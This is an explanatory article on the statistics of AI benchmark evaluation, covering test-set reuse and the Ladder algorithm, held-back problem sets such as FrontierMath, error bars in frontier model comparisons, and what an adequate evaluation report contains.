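Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for competitions such as those on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public ranking. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$. If a new submission beats the team's best score by more than $\eta$, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the team doesn't learn whether the submission was slightly better or much worse.

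With a step of 7 points on 30 tasks, a new version has to solve at least three more tasks than the best one so far. In the example above, where each change affects three tasks, only about one change in 400 would pass at the start. But the Ladder would also usually hide a real improvement of 5 points.

After $t$ submissions, the chance that the published best score is more than $\varepsilon+\eta$ away from the best true score is at most

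$$\exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\frac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\ln\frac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right)$$

The first term comes from the chance error in a single score, which shrinks as $n$ grows. The second comes from the number of possible feedback histories, because each could lead the developer to a different next version and the guarantee has to cover all of them. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so there are far fewer histories than if the organiser published every score.

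Blum and Hardt ran their attack on a simulated competition with 4,000 scored labels. Kaggle's ordinary ranking soon showed a large false improvement, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's.

The guarantee weakens if one team uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

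### What the bounds promise for 30 tasks

The bounds are uninformative for test sets of a few dozen tasks. After ten submissions on 30 tasks, the Ladder's 95% bound on the error exceeds 100 percentage points, whatever the step size. The table shows how many tasks would guarantee, with 95% confidence, errors of at most 10 percentage points for ten versions of a model.

| Method | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
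| All ten versions fixed before the first test | 300 |
| New tasks for every version | 3,000 |
| Ladder, best score only | 26,000 |
| Thresholdout, budget of one | 1,000,000 |

These figures come from proofs that cover even the worst possible developer, and their constants are loose, so ordinary use needs far fewer tasks. Still, for ten versions, writing new tasks each time takes fewer tasks in total than either algorithm needs for its guarantee. The Ladder's guarantee takes fewer only above roughly 80 versions, when it needs more than 30,000 tasks.

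### The ImageNet replication

Reusing large test sets has done much less harm in practice than the worst case would suggest. For years, researchers tuned image classifiers against the same 50,000 test images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. According to the summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), accuracy fell by 11–14% on the new set, but the models kept nearly the same order, and old and new scores lay close to a straight line.

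Later models kept much of their apparent gains on the new images. Those gains should have largely disappeared if years of reuse had produced mostly false progress, so the drop more likely happened because the new images were somewhat harder or different. Recht's team saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a smaller image test. A later study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions also found little serious overfitting.

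Blum and Hardt had already offered an explanation. If researchers mostly ignore small differences and build only on clear improvements, they are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

This reassurance doesn't apply to a set of 30 tasks. By the $\sqrt{k/n}$ rule, an attacker could inflate the score as much with one test on 30 items as with about 1,700 tests on 50,000.

### Evidence from language models

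Fregonara and colleagues tested the effect directly by training 36,000 models on two image tests and three language tasks. For each model design and random split of the data, they tried 30 hyperparameter settings (choices made before training, such as the learning rate) and picked the best using either a separate validation set or the test set itself. Tuning on the test set raised scores significantly on all five benchmarks, but the gain was often smaller than the variation from other sources of noise. When they tuned every model this way, the rankings barely changed.

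The result is reassuring for rankings in which all developers have had the same access to the test, but not for comparisons between a newcomer and a developer that has already tuned on it. The experiment was also a mild test of reuse, since the 30 settings were chosen at random rather than in response to earlier scores. The language models were small, with at most 142 million parameters.

GSM1k offers some evidence about larger models. Most leading models did about as well on its new problems as on the original GSM8K problems, so neither contamination nor repeated testing can have inflated their GSM8K scores much.

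In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) give a reason for more caution. Language model tests often report separate scores for categories such as coding and reasoning, and a version that doesn't improve the total may still score best in one of them. As a result, many more submissions produce useful feedback, which weakens the Ladder explanation.

Researchers attacked four existing tests using two real models and many "routers", each of which randomly picked which of the two models answered each question. One attacker saw a router's total score only if it set a new record. The other saw a router's category scores unless an earlier router had done at least as well in every category and better in one. Each attacker then built a final router by majority vote. A "false winner" is a final router that came first when ranked against the real models on the reused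 questions but not on a held-out set.

| Test | Routers submitted | False winners, record totals only | False winners, category scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61.2% | 100% |

No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. The attack is deliberate and takes thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But even the attacker who saw only record totals often succeeded, so publishing only new records does not protect a ranking from a determined attacker.

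### Fewer tests and vaguer answers

The simplest defence is to test each model only once, but then the evaluator can't let a developer fix a minor fault and try again. Each model's score can also still influence the developer's next model.

Kaggle's second defence is to split the test data. One part determines the public ranking during the contest, and the other determines the final result. With 30 tasks, an even split would leave 15 for each purpose.

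Reporting only pass or fail is more promising for small sets. Dwork and colleagues analyse this approach under the name SparseValidate. If the evaluator retires the tasks after the first pass, every earlier answer is "fail", so the developer could have written down the whole sequence of versions in advance. The evaluator then needs only the usual correction for the number of attempts.

This works even with 30 tasks, but it greatly reduces the test's power. In the earlier example of a test against a 60% rate, the pass mark was 23 solved tasks. If the developer may try ten versions, the pass mark rises to 26, and a version with a true rate of 80% passes 26% of the time instead of 76%.

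### NIST's secret test environment

A third party can also keep the tasks and run the models itself. In July 2026, NIST (2026) set out plans for such a service, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), with testing due to begin in August. Organisations can submit data for a new test, or a model to run on the existing ones. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty, and eventually to offer hundreds of tests.

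AITE is still small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which ask models to interpret images:

| Test | What the model does | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Classifies measurements from tiny electronic devices | 641 |
| Human genome | Checks whether software identified genetic variants correctly | 10,000 |
| Public safety | Decides whether video frames show an emergency | 3,000 |

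NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for only one example model. The model did slightly worse than guessing on the genome test, with an average error rate of 56% (95% interval: 55% to 57%). NIST cautions in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* that results on these tests may not carry over to new tasks.

Keeping the data secret prevents contamination, but developers can still learn from published scores. They would need many more submissions to gain much from those scores on tests with 641 to 10,000 trials each than on a set of 30.

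### Who has seen FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how complicated access can become. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 original problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI held those solutions back to test models on problems whose solutions no AI developer had.

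Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives more exact numbers for the problems that are not public. OpenAI had the questions for all 290 of these problems in the main set, called Tiers 1–3, and the solutions to 237. It had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 in the harder Tier 4, and Epoch AI held back the other 20 entirely.

In a statement in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI mentions a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. A company could keep such an agreement and still test one version after another on the problems, which is why a held-back set is useful.

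| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

Epoch AI reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant. With 237 and 53 problems in the two groups, the 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of 7.5 points, so the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 21 points or more. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 held-back problems and 5 of the other 28. An exact test of that difference gives p = 0.03, but an unfair advantage would produce a difference in the opposite direction. The held-back Tier 4 problems may be easier, and scores of other developers' models on the same two groups would help to check this.

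Secrecy has other drawbacks. Fewer people can look for mistakes, and the June 2026 update in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Testing a model through its developer's service also sends the questions to that developer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through another host for data security. That host failed so often that Epoch AI scored only a random 100 of the 290 problems, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

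### A year's supply of fresh tasks

Suppose an evaluator can write 30 good tasks a month. Detecting a 10-point lead between two models at 80% accuracy takes 126 tasks. If the evaluator uses each task for only one comparison, the first result comes in month five, the second in month nine and the third in month 13.

Sharing tasks between models makes the supply go much further:

| Plan | Tasks per comparison | Comparisons in the first year |
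|---|---|---|
| New tasks for every comparison | 126 | 2 |
| Latest five months of tasks, one new model a month against its predecessor | 150 | 8 |
| All of the year's tasks, 20 models, every pair | 360 | 190 |

The last plan is feasible because 323 tasks are enough for all 190 pairs, even with a Bonferroni correction. The same tasks remain a valid test for many models if every developer has finished its model before seeing any scores. The evaluator therefore has to withhold all results until the end of the year, when some of the models may be out of date. A model released during the year can take part only if the earlier tasks are still secret.

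The five-month plan gives faster results and allows 12 comparisons in later years. Each task contributes to five monthly scores before the evaluator retires it, which limits how long a developer can adapt to it. The evaluator has to run the predecessor on each new batch to keep the comparison paired. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that constantly changing a test makes it harder to track progress.

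Retiring tasks sooner leaves less time for adaptation but also fewer tasks to test on. If the evaluator keeps each batch for three months, as MathArena does with its final-answer questions, only 90 tasks are in use at once, and the smallest lead a comparison can reliably detect rises to about 12 points.

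## How recent frontier claims report uncertainty

Most published test results for language models include no measure of uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers appeared at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so the figure doesn't cover developers' launch announcements or anything more recent. The figure is also approximate, because reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice and their agreement across all questions was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52).

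Error bars would not be enough for many of these benchmarks, because an interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the tasks are a random sample. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks had any tasks chosen at random from a defined range, and 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, where contestants can't use calculators, so the organisers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well it would handle larger numbers.

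Developers' charts now show error bars more often, but readers often can't tell what the bars mean. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that almost all the bars show one standard error either side of the score, a range that captures the true value only about 68% of the time. The only report Arawjo found with labelled 95% intervals came from METR, a research group that tests AI agents. Scale AI's full ranking labels its margins only as a "range". Anthropic describes some recent bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals. If the phrase means redrawing the attempts at each problem, the bars leave out the variation between problems and are too narrow for claims about accuracy on similar problems outside the test.

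Arawjo asks developers to plot 95% intervals instead. These work well for single scores, but neither kind of bar reliably shows whether one model beats another. If two bars of one standard error just touch and the models attempted separate tasks, the gap between their scores has a p-value of 0.16. If they attempted the same tasks once each, by Wang's rule the standard error of the gap is about equal to that of one score, and the p-value is 0.046. For two 95% intervals that just touch, the p-values are 0.006 and 0.0001 respectively. A developer who claims a lead should therefore publish an interval for the gap.

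### Gaps between generations and between rivals

The table lists six comparisons from the second half of 2026 to check whether new frontier models improve so much that error bars hardly matter, as developers could argue. The last column gives the number of tasks that a paired comparison needs for 80% power, assuming one attempt per task and the variance from Wang's rule.

| Test | Models | Scores | Tasks needed |
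|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 Pro | 98% and 38% | 12 |
| Terminal Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.9% and 37.3% | 45 |
| DeepSWE | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% and 54% | 103 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% and 65.7% | 330 |
| Terminal Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% and 55.8% | 4,300 |
| Senior SWE-Bench | Leading models | 25.0% and 24.4% | 41,000 |

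Wang's rule does not hold for a gap of 60 points, so the FrontierMath figure comes from the exact sign test, under the assumption that GPT-5.4 Pro solved no problems that Astra missed.

The FrontierMath result supports the objection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest set. The newsletter Latent Space reports 97.6%, which matches 41 of 42 problems solved. The 95% Wilson interval for 41 of 42 is 88% to 99.6%. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 non-public problems.

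In between, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, which may have raised later scores. But even if GPT-5.4 Pro failed all the faulty problems solely because of the errors, it would have solved only 18 of the 28 sound ones (64%), and the remaining gap of 33 points is more than three standard errors. Astra's score is strongest as evidence if it includes the 20 problems that Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI, because with only one failure overall, Astra would have solved at least 19 of them.

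The software company MindStudio writes that Astra wins clearly on the command-line test Terminal Bench 4.0, and cites its scores against both GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's rival model. Astra leads Sol by 21 points and Fable 5.1 by 2. On 100 tasks, the margin of error for a lead would be about ±10 points, so the scores would support the claim that Astra beats Sol but not the claim that it beats Fable 5.1.

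Comparisons between generations aren't always so clear. OpenAI reports that Astra beat Sol by 6.9 points on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. A lead of that size is statistically significant only if the test has about 160 tasks or more, and detecting it reliably takes twice as many. Astra had a much larger advantage in speed, taking roughly 40 minutes per task compared with Sol's 75.

A large gap in scores can also mislead for reasons other than chance. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. MindStudio points out that OpenAI's chart shows this score beside older models' results from less favourable conditions. Adding more tasks would make the comparison more precise but would not correct for the difference in conditions.

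### Two software tests with opposite problems

DeepSWE consists of 113 programming tasks, with four attempts at each. *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, on the programmer Dan Luu's website, compares GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 task by task. Luu counts 57 tasks on which GPT-5.5 did better, 22 on which Opus 4.8 did better and 34 ties. A sign test on the 57-22 split gives a p-value of about 0.0001. The difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 190 pairs among 20 models, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for GPT-5.5's lead.

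Luu still considers the result worthless as a guide to which model to use. Only one of the four Rust tasks on which the models differed was vaguely like Luu's own work. The other tasks on which they differed were in languages for which Luu rarely uses coding agents or uses them only for trivial jobs. This objection concerns which tasks the claim covers and doesn't affect the statistics. The data support a claim that GPT-5.5 is better at tasks like those in DeepSWE, but a programmer who does different work needs a different sample.

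On Senior SWE-Bench, by contrast, the gap itself is negligible. To count as a "tasteful solve", a solution must pass several criteria, including being less than twice as long as the reference solution. On one task, Opus 4.7 wrote code that looked equivalent to the reference but spread it over more lines, and failed. Each model made one attempt per task, and an AI model graded part of the result.

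Luu had the same answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 regraded ten times, with what appeared to be the same grader. The new verdict on tastefulness differed from the official one 23% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader, the number of solutions judged tasteful fell by more than half for both models. A headline gap of 0.6 points is unreliable when the choice of grader matters this much, regardless of the number of tasks.

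*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 professional fields but calls it bad at software engineering. For models that score near 50%, 206 tasks can reliably detect a lead of about 10 points. A verdict on a single field needs a much larger gap. If the fields are of equal size, each has about 19 tasks, which can reliably detect only leads of about 32 points or more.

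### Eleven tasks from Epoch AI's own work

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. There were 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The team graded the models against the standards it sets for employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average, but the team would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

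This is partly a claim about what the models can't do. If a model fails all 11 tasks, the 95% upper limit on its success rate for similar tasks is 24%. Testing six models doesn't lower this limit, because they all attempted the same 11 tasks. The result is strong evidence that these models couldn't do most of Epoch AI's work unaided, but they might still be able to do almost a quarter of it.

The choice of tasks weakens the claim further, because removing each task once a model can do it guarantees that the models fail the rest. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-drawing task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the 11 tasks exclude it, putting it back gives Fable 5.1 one success in 12 and raises the upper limit on its success rate to 34%.

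In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. If the test again had 11 tasks, the uncertainty in that lead depends on how much the gap varied between tasks. A standard deviation of 20 points would give a 95% interval of about 4 to 30 points, and with a standard deviation above about 25 points, the interval would include zero. For the lead to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided exact sign test, Fable 5.2 would have to do better on at least 10 of the 11 tasks.

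The October tie between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra does not show that they are equally good at this work, because with the same standard deviation of 20 points, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −11 to +11 points.

### What an interval around an index means

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI put Fable 5.2 at 174, 5 points above the previous record of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, that gap is about four months of progress.

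Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals for the index. Fable 5, from June, scored 162.5 with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. If the two newer scores have intervals of the same width and their errors are independent, the 5-point lead has a standard error of 2.8 points, a 95% interval of −0.4 to 10.4 points, and a p-value of 0.07.

The errors in the models' scores are probably not independent. The scale has two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and intervals tend to be wider for models further from them. The interval for GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6, is 2.3 points wide, while Fable 5's is 6.4. Part of the extra width is presumably uncertainty about how far to stretch the scale above 150, which moves all the top models' scores in the same direction. If so, Fable 5.2's lead was more certain than the two separate intervals suggest. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched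 Fable 5.2's score.

The benchmarks in an index are themselves a sample, and an index built from a different selection could rank the models differently. Adding 10,000 questions to one benchmark would establish a model's score on that benchmark almost exactly but would provide little information about the others, so the number of tasks doesn't determine how precise the index is. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

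Index scores also change when the model stays the same. Astra scored 166 at its launch in September and 169 by November, and Fable 5.1 rose from 164 to 166 by late October. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 in one table and 154.0 in another. Shifts of up to 3 points are large compared with a 5-point lead, so a comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same version of the index.

Another composite index changed even more between versions. According to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), many comparisons reported that Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 on an outdated version, but both models scored 53 on the current one. A confidence interval covers errors in measuring a fixed quantity, so it doesn't account for the publisher redefining that quantity.

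### What an interval around a time horizon means

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, an evaluator can fit a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance of success is 50%.

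Suppose $\beta$ is 0.6, so that doubling a task's length from $h$ lowers the chance of success from 50% to 35%. With 30 tasks close to the horizon, the success rate has a standard error of 9.1 percentage points. Near the horizon, the curve falls by about 15 points per doubling, so this error corresponds to 0.6 doublings. A 95% interval then extends by a factor of about 2.3 in each direction. For an estimated horizon of 10 hours, it runs from about 4 to 23 hours.

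Even an interval this wide can be useful, because horizons can double several times between generations of models. With the same 30 tasks, an evaluator could reliably detect a roughly threefold difference between two models' horizons. A gain of 20% or 30% would be far too small to detect reliably.

The lengths of the tasks matter as much as their number. A task the model completes 95% of the time provides only about a fifth as much information about the horizon as one it completes half the time, so it takes about 160 of the easier tasks to provide as much information as 30 of the harder ones. If a model completes everything in the set, the results give a lower limit for its horizon but no upper limit. The interval also assumes that the human times are right. If skilled people need twice as long as the evaluator recorded, every model's horizon doubles.

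### Claims without a number

Developers make some of their most important claims in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release, and often state their conclusions in words. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.1 system card that the model "substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all cyber evaluations." It named four of these evaluations, including ExploitBench and Firefox 147.

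Agreement between several tests is useful evidence because one lucky result can't produce it. But if each of the four named tests counts as a single coin toss, a 4-0 split has a two-sided p-value of 0.125, which is weak evidence. The claim therefore depends on the size of the lead within each test. If the tasks in Firefox 147 all concern one version of one browser, as the name suggests, they are related, which weakens the evidence further.

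In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research and was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". A small test can support a claim that a model lacks a capability if the model is far from the threshold. Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold at solving half of a representative set of research tasks. A model that solves 6 of 30 has a 95% Wilson interval of 10% to 37%, well below 50%. The same result would not show that the model almost never succeeds, and the evaluator would still have to defend the threshold and the choice of tasks.

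### Official guidance

NIST published AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The practices are voluntary and preliminary, and cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, discusses the draft's reporting practices in detail. Under the draft, evaluators should include a statistical analysis that splits the variation in a score as Miller does. The draft also notes that factors outside the analysis, such as prompt format, can change the results. It recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each item as well as totals. It describes releasing test transcripts as an emerging practice.

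Without results for each item, the 57-22 split on DeepSWE would have appeared only as a gap between 67% and 54%. In the worst case, where each model either always or never solves any given task, an unpaired interval for that gap runs from almost 0 to 26 points.

The Princeton team wants the draft guidance to require several runs of each task, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The team ran 14 models five times per task and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Each position makes sense for a different kind of claim. An evaluator who claims that an agent is dependable has to repeat tasks to find out whether it fails on the same ones each time. For a claim about generalized accuracy, adding new tasks usually helps more.

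In their checklist, Bean and colleagues ask benchmark authors to report the sample size, justify its statistical power and give uncertainty estimates for all main scores. The checklist doesn't cover how many versions of a model the developer tried or how often anyone looked at the results. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the 2026 ICLR conference, concludes that the statistical tools already exist but evaluators have adopted them unevenly.

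### What an adequate report contains

An evaluator can fit the necessary information into a short table. This invented example compares a new model, A, with its predecessor, B:

| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Target | Generalized accuracy on final-answer contest mathematics |
| Tasks | 130 problems from four contests, July to October 2026; no known duplicates |
| Training cutoffs | June 2026 for A, January 2026 for B |
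| Attempts | One per model and problem, with the developer's recommended settings |
| Scores | A 104 of 130, or 80% (95% Wilson interval 72–86%); B 91 of 130, or 70% (62–77%) |
| Planned comparison | A against B, two-sided mid-p McNemar test, chosen before testing |
| Result | Split 19-6, p = 0.009; lead of 10 points (95% Bonett-Price interval 2–17) |
| Looks at the results | One, after the last contest |
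| Models tested | A and B only; no other versions of A |

Each line can change the conclusion. If the evaluator had tested ten versions of A and reported the best, a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.005, and the lead would no longer be significant. If the evaluator had checked the results after each contest, ready to stop at any point, an ordinary p-value would overstate the evidence. If A's training data ran to September, some of the problems would be fresh for B but not for A.

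The target also has to specify which system produced the answers. Claude Fable 5 declined some requests, and some products then passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a customer would get, including refusals and answers from Opus 4.8. On a 30-task test, three affected tasks could move the score by 10 percentage points, more than the score's standard error. Neither approach is wrong, but their scores aren't comparable.

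The evaluator should also publish a file with one row per task, giving its source, its date and each model's result on every attempt. If the tasks must stay secret, code numbers can replace their text. With this file, readers can apply a different statistical test, group related tasks or add another model to the comparison.
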